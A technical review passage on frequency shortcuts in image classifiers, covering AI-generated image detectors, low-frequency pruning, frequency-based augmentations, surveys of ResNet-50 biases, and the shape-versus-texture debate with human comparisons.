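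*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, 2026) studies inpainting, in which a program replaces part of a photograph with generated content. Many of these programs run the whole photograph through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into fewer numbers and then reconstructs it. The reconstruction slightly weakens high frequencies everywhere, including outside the replaced part.

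The researchers removed this trace from the background by pasting the original pixels back around the generated part, which stayed exactly as it was. In a separate test, they passed untouched photographs through the autoencoder without generating anything. For one detector, called Corvi2023, the results cover all the combinations of cue and class:

| Picture | Generated content | Trace in the background | Share labelled fake |
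|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inpainting | yes | yes | 89% |
| Inpainting with the original background restored | yes | no | 11% |
| Real photograph passed through the autoencoder | no | yes | 91% |
| Untouched photograph | no | no | under 1% |

The detector's output depends mainly on the trace and very little on the generated content. Replacing all the generated pixels with real ones, with the rest of the processing unchanged, shifted the share of images labelled fake by about one percentage point.

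Across 16 detectors, those that did best on ordinary inpainting generally lost the most when the background was restored. Two commercial services fell from over 90% accuracy to about 55%, where guessing gives 50%. The size of the generated regions can't explain the drop. Half of them cover no more than about 4% of the picture, which leaves little to detect, but the detectors did well on ordinary inpainting with the same regions.

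This trace is a broad weakening of high frequencies, unlike the narrow sets in the dominant frequency maps. As with the zebra's stripes, whether it is a shortcut depends on the task. A trace of the generator is good evidence when a program generated the picture from scratch, but in an edited photograph it shows only that the file went through an autoencoder, which also happens to photographs with no generated content.

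Removing the frequency cue from the training data doesn't guarantee a better detector. *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection* (2025) describes DDA, a method that builds training pairs of real and synthetic images matched in both pixels and frequencies. When Nebioglu and colleagues restored the original backgrounds, the DDA detector's accuracy still fell from 97.6% to 58.4%.

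## Retraining with frequencies removed or perturbed

To find out what a network learns without certain frequencies, researchers have to remove them from both the training and test images and train a new network. Filtering only the test images shows how well an already trained network performs without those frequencies. The main weakness of that test is that the filtered images no longer resemble the training set, a problem that retraining avoids.

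If the retrained network does worse, the missing frequencies contained useful information. If it does equally well, they were replaceable, although the original network may still have relied on them. An improvement is the most informative result, because removing frequencies can't add information to a picture. It means that ordinary training had made poor use of the frequencies that remain. Şirin and colleagues report gains of this kind.

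### Removing the lowest diagonals

They use the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform that needs only real numbers. Apart from a scaling factor, it computes

$$C(k,l)=\sum_{x,y} I(x,y)\cos\frac{\pi k(2x+1)}{2N}\cos\frac{\pi l(2y+1)}{2N}$$

where $k$ and $l$ count half-cycles across and down the picture. The results form a square with $C(0,0)$, the overall brightness, in the top left corner. A diagonal contains all the coefficients with the same $k+l$, so the first diagonal has one coefficient, the second has two, and so on. Removing the first 17 diagonals from a picture 224 pixels wide deletes 153 of its 50,176 coefficients, or 0.3%. None of them is finer than 8 cycles per image, but under the $1/f$ rule they hold more than half of the energy, leaving out overall brightness.

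Şirin and colleagues trained a network from scratch at every level of pruning and treated the red, green and blue channels alike. They chose four datasets in which fine, repeated patterns matter more than outlines: colorectal tissue (77,000 images), fabrics (350,000), ground terrain (30,000), and a mix of photographs and AI-generated pictures (35,000). They used CIFAR-10 for comparison and also tested galaxy and satellite images, which combine shape and texture.

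Removing the lowest-frequency diagonals raised ResNet-50's in-distribution accuracy by up to 10% on the four texture datasets, but by only 0.6% on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 0.3%. Removing middle or high frequencies made little difference.

These figures are percentage points, although they appear in the paper with a per cent sign. With the standard settings, terrain accuracy rose from 69.3% to 77.3%, a gain of 8 points. The relative increase is 11.5%, which would exceed the paper's stated maximum of 10%. Tissue accuracy rose by about 4 points, from 0.84 to 0.88, so the largest gain was probably on the fabrics or the generated images.

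### Most of the gain comes from one number per channel

Şirin and colleagues repeated the experiment with different training settings. These are their validation accuracies in per cent, averaged over six settings:

| Diagonals removed | ResNet-50, terrain | ViT-Small, tissue | ViT-Small, terrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.0 | 78.5 | 57.5 |
| 1 | 76.0 | 82.1 | 60.7 |
| 4 | 76.8 | 82.1 | 61.1 |
| 8 | 75.9 | 82.2 | 61.7 |

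Most of the improvement comes from removing the first diagonal, which contains only the average of each colour channel. This takes away a photograph's overall brightness and tint and leaves everything else, including shadows and broad shapes. So on terrain and tissue, the "low-frequency shortcut" is mostly average colour. Fabrics needed more pruning, and ResNet-50 did best on them with the first 17 diagonals removed.

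A second measurement supports the idea that ordinary networks rely on this average. Şirin and colleagues took networks trained on complete images and removed one diagonal at a time from the test images. Removing the first diagonal lowered accuracy by 28 points on terrain and 24 on tissue. When they shrank the images from 224 to 56 pixels, the losses grew to 47 and 35 points. Removing the average brightness badly distorts a picture, which could explain such losses, but the CIFAR-10 network had no comparable weakness.

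The gain may have come from stopping the network from using average colour as a shortcut in place of texture. Alternatively, brightness may vary so much within each class that removing it makes the texture easier to learn from a limited number of examples. Training on complete images with random changes in brightness and tint would be a useful comparison, because it makes average colour unreliable without deleting it.

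Removing the low frequencies raised accuracy in 10 of 12 combinations of model and texture dataset, but lowered it for the two vision transformers trained on fabrics, ViT-Small and ViT-Tiny. Şirin and colleagues attribute the drops to a stronger low-frequency bias in transformers and to distracting content in the pictures, many of which show fashion models. But the cut of a garment may also be a real clue to its fabric. The paper calls low-frequency shortcuts universal, but its definition requires in-distribution accuracy to improve, so these two cases don't meet it.

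### Choosing the pruning level

Şirin and colleagues report their main results as accuracies on the validation images, which they also used to choose the best point in training and the best number of diagonals to remove. Choosing the point in training affects every network, but choosing the number of diagonals favours the pruned networks, because they get several attempts and the unpruned network gets only one.

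For ResNet-50 on terrain, the advantage from picking the best pruning level is small. With the standard settings, the best of the eight levels reached 77.3% and the average was 76.7%, so picking the best accounts for about 0.7 of the 8 points. In all twelve training settings, every pruned network beat the unpruned one. The same pattern holds on test images not used in the selection.

The choice of pruning level matters more for ViT-Small. The paper reports that pruning improves the model's accuracy in every setting, but in one terrain setting, accuracy fell from 59.7% to between 34.7% and 58.4% when one to six diagonals were removed. Only the networks without the first seven or eight diagonals did better than the original. Training was evidently unstable in that setting, and basing the claim on the best of eight levels hides the instability.

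### Fog, blur and new backgrounds

Fog mostly changes low frequencies, so it should harm a network that depends on them. Mild fog lowered the accuracy of the unpruned texture networks by as much as 70 points. Removing low frequencies from the training and test images raised accuracy under fog by up to 40 points.

Part of that gain may come from cleaner test images, because the researchers removed the lowest diagonals after adding the fog, which removed some of the fog too. To separate the two effects, they could replace only the lowest diagonals of a foggy image with those of the clean original and give it to the unpruned network. If the network's accuracy recovered, those few frequencies would account for the damage. The 40-point figure is also the best over all pruning levels, and someone who doesn't know that the test images will be foggy can't choose the level that way.

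Removing a shortcut can make a network vulnerable to a different kind of corruption. Blur hardly affected the unpruned networks, which made little use of fine detail. After pruning, accuracy on blurred images rose in some cases and fell in others, because the new networks had learned more informative detail but blur weakens it. Fog also damages some of this detail, so even the best accuracy under fog stayed well below the accuracy on clean images.

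On galaxy and satellite images, pruning lowered in-distribution accuracy by about 1 point but raised average accuracy over fog, blur and elastic distortion by up to 3 to 7 points. These networks depended heavily on low frequencies, but this did not reduce their accuracy on ordinary test images.

NICO++, a collection of 60 kinds of object photographed against different backgrounds, is a more realistic test. Şirin and colleagues trained on four backgrounds, such as grass and water, and tested on a fifth. Pruning improved accuracy by 8 points on one split and 4 on another, and also raised it on seven others. Rabbits and flowers have distinctive shapes, so the benefit isn't limited to textures. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 may have improved so little because its training and test pictures have the same kinds of background.

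### Large pretrained models

The same study tests five large models that others had trained on much bigger collections. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP learned from images paired with text. Hibou-L and CONCH are specialised for tissue images, and CONCH also learned from text. The third column gives the accuracy lost when one low-frequency diagonal is removed from the test images.

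| Model | Parameters and dataset | Loss from one low diagonal | Accuracy as more diagonals are removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 86 million, terrain | 6 and 5 points for the lowest | rises by up to 1.5 points |
| DINOv3 | 840 million, terrain | 3 and 2.6 points | stable at first, then falls |
| CLIP | 151 million, terrain | 14, 8, 15 and 11 points | falls sharply |
| Hibou-L | 300 million, tissue | 6 to 9 points | stable at first, then falls |
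| CONCH | 307 million, tissue | large | falls sharply |

DINOv2 also gained up to 4 points on corrupted images. Şirin and colleagues conclude that DINOv2 still has a shortcut, which DINOv3 mitigates because of its size. They argue that CLIP and CONCH depend so heavily on low frequencies that these models can't make up for the loss. The researchers suspect that text is partly responsible, because training on broad descriptions of pictures encourages models to learn broad features.

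These experiments provide weaker evidence than the others because only a final linear layer was trained. The rest of each model stayed frozen, and its features had been learned from complete images. A sharp drop in performance for CLIP may mean only that its fixed features work badly on pruned images, as in an ordinary filtering test. It doesn't show what CLIP would have learned from pruned images. The comparison between DINOv2 and DINOv3 doesn't isolate the effect of size, since the two also differ in their training.

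On tissue, the small ResNet-50 trained on pruned images reached an accuracy of 0.88, ahead of CONCH at 0.82 and close to Hibou-L at 0.90. This may be the study's most useful result for practitioners with specialised datasets, though 0.88 is the accuracy at the best pruning level.

### Why the better cue can lose

In 2023, Wang and colleagues claimed that classifiers first learn whichever frequencies best distinguish the classes, whether low or high. The texture results seem to contradict this, because ordinary networks rely on low frequencies even though higher ones allow better accuracy. Wang and colleagues examined the first few hundred weight updates, while the texture study examined finished networks. But if networks learned frequencies based only on how well they distinguish the classes, they should still rely on the higher ones by the end of training.

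Signal strength explains part of the difference. Low frequencies are much stronger than high ones in photographs, and Hermann and colleagues found that a network can rely more on a strong cue than on a more predictive one. In the synthetic datasets, each picture of the most distinctive class contained only one frequency band, so a picture with high frequencies had no stronger low ones for the network to use instead.

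Lin and colleagues provide evidence that networks fail to learn useful class information from high frequencies. They computed histograms of oriented gradients, a hand-designed summary of edge directions, for frequency-filtered CIFAR-10 images. These histograms differed noticeably between classes even at the highest frequencies, whereas the features of a trained ResNet-50 barely differed between classes at those frequencies.

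Strength can't fully explain why networks favour low frequencies, though. Low frequencies are also strong in CIFAR-10, yet networks trained on it spread their reliance more evenly. The fabric results are even harder to explain by strength. After the first diagonal is removed, the next few are still far stronger than the fine detail, yet removing that one diagonal was enough to stop ResNet-50 favouring low frequencies. ViT-Small went on favouring the lowest ones that remained. Both networks trained on the same pictures, so the difference must come from the networks or their training.

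*Neural Anisotropy Directions* (2020) isolates this effect with a large family of artificial datasets. Each dataset has two classes that a single Fourier wave separates perfectly, and the wave differs between datasets. A linear classifier can solve them all, but modern convolutional networks succeed on some and do poorly on others. How easily a network extracts a frequency therefore depends on the network's architecture as well as on the image.

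Average colour is about as easy to extract as a cue can be, because it is present at every pixel and needs no pattern detector. A texture that shifts from picture to picture needs a kernel tuned to it and a nonlinear step. Şirin and colleagues add an effect called gradient starvation, in which a cue learned early removes the error that would have driven the network to learn other cues. For example, a two-class network starts by giving the correct class a probability of 0.5, so the error signal is 0.5. Once colour alone raises that probability to 0.95 on the training images, the signal left for learning texture is 0.05, a tenth of what it was.

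This explanation works only if colour predicts the class of most training images, even if it fails on new ones. That is plausible when a dataset contains many pictures taken in the same light. It would also weaken the contradiction, because the "better" frequencies in the texture study are those that work on validation images, whereas gradient descent uses only the training images. Low frequencies could separate the classes as well as high ones do in the training images and still generalise worse.

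Strength and ease of extraction together fit both studies better than distinctiveness does, but neither study varies the two separately. An experiment could do so by rescaling every frequency to the same average amplitude and retraining on images with no frequencies removed. If strength is the main cause, networks should stop favouring low frequencies. If they still favour them, ease of extraction is the better explanation.

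### Training on other classes' frequencies

Instead of deleting a fixed band, an augmentation can make suspect frequencies unreliable as a guide to the class. *DFM-X*, by the Twente group, does this with dominant frequency maps. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary ResNet18 and compute a map for each class.
2. In every epoch of a new training run, select a share of the training images at random, such as 50%.
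3. Filter each selected image with the map of a randomly chosen class, and leave it unchanged if the map belongs to its own class.

A truck image may contain only the frequencies that mattered most for ships, still labeled "truck". The new network must recognize the truck from those frequencies, so it can no longer treat their presence as a sign of a ship. The maps come from the group's older, order-dependent algorithm from 2022. As the paper describes it, the algorithm uses test images, so a little information from the test set enters training.

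These are the accuracies of ResNet18 in per cent, with half of the images selected. CIFAR-C is a corrupted version of CIFAR-10.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-C |
|---|---|---|
| No extra augmentation | 92.2 | 77.5 |
| DFM-X | 92.1 | 81.4 |
| AugMix | 93.4 | 83.5 |
| AugMix and DFM-X | 92.0 | 84.6 |
| AutoAugment | 93.5 | 82.8 |
| AutoAugment and DFM-X | 92.7 | 84.4 |

DFM-X also helped against adversarial attacks. Under a strong attack that could change each pixel by up to 4 of its 255 brightness steps, accuracy rose from 38% to 46%. AutoAugment alone lowered it to 32%.

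The paper attributes these gains to the new networks using a wider range of frequencies, but it reports only accuracy and does not test those networks for shortcuts. It also has no comparison with random masks of the same size. Filtering half of the training images might make a network more robust even if the masks do not mark shortcuts.

Such a check would need new maps. During training, images filtered with the ship map never show ships, so the network can learn that visible traces of this filtering rule out the ship label. If researchers tested it with the old ship map, it might rarely predict "container ship" or "ship" even if it still relied on the same frequencies in unfiltered images.

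### Two adversarial changes to the amplitudes

He and colleagues use the network's own gradients during training to find changes that make each image harder to classify, so they don't need maps from an earlier network. They were motivated by Pinson and colleagues' equation, which relates learning speed to the strength of frequencies in the dataset. Both of their modules change the frequency amplitudes and keep the phases.

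Adversarial amplitude uncertainty augmentation (AAUA) perturbs an image's low frequencies. It computes the mean and variance of the amplitudes inside a low-frequency square of random size. It then estimates how much each varies between the images in the current batch, and shifts them in the direction that raises the loss. After five such steps, it rescales the low-frequency amplitudes to match the new mean and variance and rebuilds the image.

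Adversarial amplitude dropout (AAD) can remove frequencies from anywhere in the spectrum. It computes how sensitive the loss is to each frequency's amplitude, scales the results to between 0 and 1, and uses them as the probabilities of setting each frequency to zero, so it tends to remove the frequencies to which the network is most sensitive. The scaling formula printed in the paper would never remove anything, apparently because it subtracts the maximum instead of the minimum. An additional loss term penalises the network when its predictions for the original and altered images differ.

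The main test uses PACS, which has photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Each network is trained on one style and tested on the other three. Average accuracy was 67.9% with AAUA and AAD together, compared with 46.1% for ordinary training and 70.4% for one competing method. Removing AAUA lowered accuracy by 4.0 points, while removing AAD lowered it by 1.4.

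Unlike *DFM-X*, this study measures shortcuts after training, using the average true and false positive rates on filtered ImageNet-10 images. FACT is an earlier augmentation that mixes the amplitude spectra of different images.

| ResNet18 trained with | Average true positive rate | Average false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| No extra augmentation | 0.286 | 0.041 |
| FACT | 0.274 | 0.048 |
| AAUA only | 0.265 | 0.068 |
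| AAD only | 0.280 | 0.083 |
| AAUA and AAD | 0.212 | 0.030 |

AAUA and AAD each raise the false positive rate when used alone, and only the combination lowers both rates. He et al. suggest that AAUA shifts the network away from low frequencies but leads it to learn new high-frequency shortcuts, which AAD then removes. That would explain why AAUA alone raises the false positive rate, but not why AAD alone has the highest one.

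The drop in the true positive rate corresponds to a fall from 143 to 106 correct answers among 500 filtered images, and AutoAugment's rates are still much lower by the same measure. The drop is probably too large to be chance variation between images, but it comes from single averages, and a different training run might give a different result. The averages also don't show which classes changed, or whether the shortcuts would return with a larger map, as the zebra's did after standard augmentation.

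### Adding random waves

A simpler approach is to make every frequency slightly unreliable. In *Fourier-basis functions to bridge augmentation gap*, Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio (2024) add a single wave to each colour channel of a training image. They choose its frequency and direction at random, and draw its strength from a distribution in which strong waves are rare. The method, called AFA, doesn't require a search for shortcuts and takes about twice the computation of standard training. The adversarial method AugMax takes eight times as much.

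The waves make the pictures look unnatural, so the network processes them through separate batch normalisation layers, and the loss averages the errors on ordinary and altered images. This separation matters. On CIFAR-10, ResNet18 reached 88.2% on corrupted images with it and 83.3% without it, compared with 73.7% for a network trained without waves. The table gives accuracies on ImageNet and two of its variants, before and after the addition of AFA:

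| Model | Ordinary test images | ImageNet-C (corruptions) | ImageNet-R (renditions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 68.9 → 68.2 | 32.9 → 35.9 | 33.1 → 32.8 |
| ResNet50 | 75.6 → 76.5 | 39.2 → 46.2 | 36.2 → 38.1 |
| CCT | 76.4 → 76.9 | 43.9 → 51.9 | 35.6 → 39.0 |

ResNet18, ResNet50 and CCT all improve on corrupted photographs. ImageNet-R is the more relevant test, because classes with frequency shortcuts did worse on it than other classes. The larger ResNet50 and CCT also improve on ImageNet-R, but ResNet18 does not.

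Vaish and colleagues added single waves to test images and found that networks trained with AFA made fewer errors, especially when the waves had middle or high frequencies. However, this test resembles the networks' training, and it measures sensitivity to an added wave. A network could ignore the wave and still recognise a class from 5% of the frequencies in its images. Testing for this would require searching for those frequencies in networks trained with AFA. The hierarchical search that Wang and colleagues published a year later makes this feasible for all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

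## Comparisons across many models and with human observers

Most of the evidence so far comes from a few networks, which may not be typical. A survey of dozens of networks can show whether those that rely on a particular frequency band are usually more robust. Some tests also compare networks with people, because people recognise objects in many of the altered pictures that mislead networks.

### 48 versions of ResNet-50

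Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 ResNet-50 networks trained only on ImageNet. The training methods included various augmentations, stylised images, adversarial training of increasing strength, and contrastive learning. Because the networks all share an architecture, it can't explain the differences between them, whereas it could explain those between CCT and ResNet50.

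The researchers define a network's low-frequency bias as

$$B_{\text{low}}=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{c}\frac{A_{\text{low}}(c)}{A},\qquad c=10,20,30,40$$

where $A$ is the accuracy on complete ImageNet pictures and $A_{\text{low}}(c)$ the accuracy on pictures that keep only the lowest $c$ per cent of the spectrum. The high-frequency bias is the same average for high-pass pictures. They then compared these biases with accuracy on four groups of tests: ordinary photographs, corrupted or unusually difficult photographs, artistic renditions, and adversarial attacks.

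Across all 48 networks, low-frequency bias had no meaningful correlation with accuracy on the first three groups but correlated positively with robustness to attacks. High-frequency bias had moderate to strong positive correlations with accuracy on the first three groups and a negative correlation with robustness to attacks. These are rank correlations, which compare only the order of the networks. With 48 networks, a correlation must reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant, so the analysis could have missed a weak relation.

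Accuracy rises as networks begin to recognise some high-pass pictures, but it soon levels off or falls. Even the network with the strongest high-frequency bias recognised only 9% of the pictures on average from high frequencies alone. Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that a slight ability to use high frequencies seems to help, but that no single bias explains how well a network generalises.

They warn that frequency shortcuts in the datasets might explain the benefit, though they doubt that such different test sets all contain the same shortcuts. However, six of their ten tests reuse ImageNet's validation photographs, so the tests are less varied than they seem. The artistic renditions are better evidence against the shortcut explanation, because high-frequency bias also accompanies higher accuracy on them, whereas Wang and colleagues found that shortcut classes did worse on ImageNet-R.

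Both biases are averages over 1,000 classes, so neither would reveal a shortcut for a single class. Surveying the shortcuts themselves would require running a search such as HFSS on every network. That search took 220 hours for ResNet18, and at the same rate 48 networks would take more than 10,000 hours. Restricting the search to a few dozen classes would shorten this considerably.

### Changing the bias directly

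Chang and colleagues changed the frequency preference of individual networks instead of comparing networks that already differed. They used three CLIP image encoders: ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. In the ResNets, they replaced the ReLUs with a curve that equals the ordinary ReLU when a parameter $\beta$ is 1 and becomes smoother as $\beta$ decreases. In the transformer, they multiplied the weights of the normalisation layers by a constant $\gamma$. They then fine-tuned each version on CIFAR-10.

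To measure a network's sensitivity to a frequency band, they gradually blend that band from one picture into another, leave the other bands unchanged, and add up how much the output changes. They treat a higher ratio of low-frequency to high-frequency sensitivity as a stronger simplicity bias. CIFAR-10.1 in the table is a newer set of test photographs for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and PGD is an adversarial attack that refines its pixel changes over several steps. The last two columns give accuracies in per cent.

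| Network | Setting | Low-to-high ratio | CIFAR-10.1 | Under PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | original | 1.59 | 90.2 | 41.2 |
| ResNet-50 | $\beta=0.8$ | 2.24 | 91.4 | 28.1 |
| ResNet-50 | $\beta=0.7$ | 2.39 | 92.3 | 26.6 |
| ResNet-101 | original | 0.57 | 91.6 | 33.9 |
| ResNet-101 | $\beta=0.8$ | 0.58 | 92.6 | 22.4 |
| ResNet-101 | $\beta=0.7$ | 0.85 | 92.3 | 22.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | $\gamma=1.2$ | 2.77 | 93.9 | 22.6 |
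| ViT-B/16 | original | 3.18 | 93.9 | 21.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | $\gamma=0.9$ | 3.31 | 94.7 | 17.3 |

Chang and colleagues conclude that a stronger simplicity bias helps on out-of-distribution data and a weaker one helps against most attacks. The CIFAR results fit this conclusion, but the gains on new photographs are small.

The results on iWildCam, a set of animal photographs from automatic cameras, are less clear. The researchers name $\beta=0.9$ as the best setting for ResNet-50, based on an average of its in-distribution and out-of-distribution F1 scores, but the out-of-distribution score fell from 27.4% to 27.0%. The transformer's out-of-distribution score rose by about 2 points whether they strengthened or weakened the bias.

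They describe several of these relations as correlations but give no coefficients for most of them, and each network has only three to five settings. They also report that CLIP models that are more sensitive to low frequencies are also more accurate without further training, but they compared only two ResNets on five datasets. The more sensitive network was more accurate on low-pass pictures in all five datasets, though by only 0.05 points in one of them, and more accurate on complete pictures in only three.

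### When a correlation misleads about cause

The two studies' results on attacks seem to conflict. Among the 48 networks, those that did well on low-pass pictures were more robust, but the changes that shifted CLIP networks towards low frequencies made them less robust. Adversarial training could explain the difference, because it shifts networks towards low frequencies, as Yin and colleagues also found, and also directly trains them to withstand attacks.

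Suppose each step of stronger adversarial training raises low-frequency bias by one unit and directly raises robustness by 10 points, while each unit of low-frequency bias lowers robustness by 2 points. Across networks trained at different strengths, robustness then rises by 8 points per unit of low-frequency bias. The correlation is perfect and positive even though the bias itself reduces robustness, and adding more networks of the same kind wouldn't reveal this.

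Among adversarially trained networks, Gavrikov and Keuper found that some low-frequency bias was associated with better robustness to attacks, but too much was associated with worse robustness. These networks differ mainly in the strength of the attack used in training, which changes their frequency preferences along with everything else they learn. The comparison therefore cannot isolate the effect of low-frequency bias on robustness.

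Changing a network directly gives better evidence of cause, but only if the change affects nothing else. The ResNet-101 results make that doubtful here. At $\beta=0.8$ the network's ratio barely changed, yet its accuracy under attack fell by more than 11 points. Either the smoother curve affects robustness in some other way or, as Chang and colleagues suspect, the ratio is unreliable at that setting.

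The attack results are also odd. The BIM attack repeats the one-step attack FGSM in smaller steps, so it should normally lower accuracy more, but the original ResNet-50 kept 88% accuracy under BIM and only 54% under FGSM. The attacks may not have worked as intended, which makes it hard to attribute the differences to frequency preferences.

### Where the idea of texture bias comes from

Researchers often describe frequency shortcuts as textures, but this does not show that the shortcuts cause networks to prefer texture to shape. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues popularized the idea of a texture bias in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019). They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make pictures with conflicting cues, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The shape bias is the number of answers that match the shape,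 divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture.

If a network sees 100 pictures that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, and gives the shape answer for 15, the texture answer for 55 and another answer for 30, its shape bias is 15/70, or 0.21. Gavrikov and Keuper measured the same value for an ordinary ResNet-50, compared with about 0.96 for people. Because the score excludes the 30 other answers, it shows which cue the network favours but not how well it recognises either.

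Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the test on several grounds. The textures contain colours and pieces of outline. They also fill the background, so texture takes up more of the picture than the object's shape does, and Hermann and colleagues found that networks rely more on whichever cue covers more of the image. Human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

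### Removing shape, texture and colour separately

Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. They cut pictures into 9 or 36 pieces and shuffled the pieces to disrupt the overall shape or the shape of parts. To weaken texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but preserves strong edges. They removed colour by converting pictures to greyscale.

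Twenty people and 12 networks sorted 800 ImageNet pictures into 16 categories. The people saw each picture for a fifth of a second. These are the percentages of their original accuracy that some of them kept:

| Observer | 9 shuffled pieces | 36 shuffled pieces | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
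| ViT | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP, vision transformer | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The basic ResNet50 lost almost three-quarters of its accuracy when the pieces of an image were shuffled. A network that recognised objects mainly by texture should cope well with this, because shuffling preserves the texture within each piece. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relies mostly on local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel. The same architecture did much better after modern training, so the weakness isn't built into convolutional networks.

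The damage isn't equal across the columns, though. By the researchers' measurements, this smoothing leaves about half of the texture, while shuffling 36 pieces leaves less than a fifth of the shape. Stronger smoothing might have brought the two losses closer together. Shuffling also creates new edges between the pieces and breaks up any texture that repeats over more than 37 pixels. The result therefore undermines the claim that ImageNet networks depend mainly on texture, but it doesn't establish how much more they depend on local shape.

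Networks trained on other kinds of images gave different results. Smoothing hurt those trained on aerial and satellite images much more, and removing colour hurt most of those trained on medical images a lot. The medical result agrees with Şirin and colleagues' finding that average colour accounts for much of the shortcut on tissue images.

*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) still describes networks as more biased towards texture than people are, so the dispute isn't over.

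### What a shortcut mask can say about texture

A dominant frequency map lists image frequencies, which don't divide neatly into shape and texture. The edges of an ear or a wheel contain middle and high frequencies, as fur does. The crossing stripes in a filtered picture can look like a texture even if the network normally uses those frequencies to find edges. The shape-based shortcut that Wang and colleagues propose for Siamese cats would be a frequency shortcut that doesn't rely on texture.

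Low-frequency bias and shape bias are related but distinct. Across the 48 ResNet-50s, Gavrikov and Keuper found a correlation of 0.66 between them, with large exceptions. The network trained on stylised images, for example, had a much higher shape bias than the ordinary network (0.81 against 0.21) but a lower low-frequency bias (0.56 against 0.63).

Shuffling the pieces of an image could help show whether a class's shortcut is a fine texture or consists of parts or outlines. If it is a fine texture, the network should still recognise complete pictures of that class after researchers shuffle the pieces. If accuracy collapses, the frequencies in the map probably belong to parts or outlines. The zebra would be a good class to test, because its narrow stripes would survive inside the pieces.

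To test whether frequency shortcuts cause texture bias, researchers would have to make the shortcut frequencies unreliable during training and then measure shape bias. *DFM-X* already includes the first step but tests only accuracy. For a class such as the zebra, "cause" may be the wrong word, since relying on the frequencies of the stripes is the same as relying on their texture.

### Which frequencies people use

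Researchers can also test which frequencies matter by adding noise to a picture instead of removing parts of it. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) used this method, called critical band masking, to test 14 people and 76 networks. They converted ImageNet pictures to greyscale, reduced the contrast to 20%, and added noise in one of seven frequency bands, each one octave wide (the upper limit was twice the lower limit).

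For each band, they estimated how much noise was needed to reduce accuracy to 50%. The less noise this took, the more the observer depended on that band. They fitted a bell-shaped curve to the seven results to find the observer's channel, the range of frequencies where noise lowers accuracy most.

The human channel was one octave wide, which matches earlier results for letters and simple stripes. The network channels ranged from 2.3 octaves for a vision transformer to almost 6 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Six octaves is a 64-fold range of frequencies, which is the distance between the centres of the lowest and highest bands tested. Networks were therefore vulnerable to coarse and fine noise that hardly affected people.

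The figure for humans is imprecise because bands an octave apart are too widely spaced to measure a channel of that width precisely. The 50% threshold may also make some networks look worse. If a network classifies only 55% of the low-contrast pictures correctly without noise, a little noise in almost any band pushes it below the threshold. Gavrikov and Keuper point out that adversarially trained networks do poorly at low contrast, and correct for this in their version of the test.

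Subramanian and colleagues found that networks with narrower channels had a stronger shape bias. The width, centre and peak sensitivity of the channel together accounted for 51% of the variation in shape bias. Among adversarially trained networks, the same three measures accounted for 66% of the variation in robustness to attacks, but wider channels went with more robustness. The researchers suggest that narrower channels might make networks more robust, but leave open whether the relation is causal. In the corrected test on 48 ResNet-50s, the centre of the channel didn't correlate with any benchmark, and the networks with the narrowest channels often weren't the best.

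A network with a wide channel may still rely on a few frequencies. The frequencies in a shortcut can be scattered over the whole spectrum, and noise in any band that contains some of them could reduce accuracy. The channel also averages over 16 categories, which may each depend on different frequencies. Adding noise and removing frequencies give different results even in people, as Subramanian and colleagues note, so the width of a channel can't confirm or rule out a shortcut found by filtering.

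### Silhouettes filled with crosses

In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published a larger comparison in *iScience*. They tested people and more than 200 networks on 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories, according to *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX. Some pictures were black silhouettes. Others showed only a texture, such as fur without an outline, or filled the frame with many small copies of an object, which kept the details but removed the usual outline.

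None of the networks matched the human pattern of results across all conditions, and people did better than the networks whenever only the silhouette was available. Models trained on images together with text were more like people overall, but not when the researchers disrupted or isolated the overall shape. This limits what can be concluded from the close match between people and CLIP in the shuffling test. Both recognised most pictures cut into nine pieces, so neither needed the overall outline there, but that is only weak evidence of how well they can use an outline when nothing else is left.

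In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with many small crosses. People still recognised them easily, but most networks failed. Deutschlandfunk (2026), a German public broadcaster, lists "crossword puzzle", "chain mail" and "Fenstergitter" among the networks' answers. "Fenstergitter" is probably ImageNet's "window screen", the class with the highest true positive rate when Wang and colleagues filtered images for ResNet18. A regular pattern can therefore prompt such labels even in an unfiltered picture. This makes it more plausible that the stripes left by a filter also prompt them, and that the rate for "window screen" is high partly because ResNet18 gives that label by default to images with such stripes.

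Repeated crosses concentrate their energy in a few frequencies, but each cross is also a small shape. Phase scrambling the pattern inside an unchanged outline would remove the crosses while keeping their frequencies. If networks still classified the image as "chain mail", the frequencies alone would be enough; otherwise, the networks must have been responding to the crosses.
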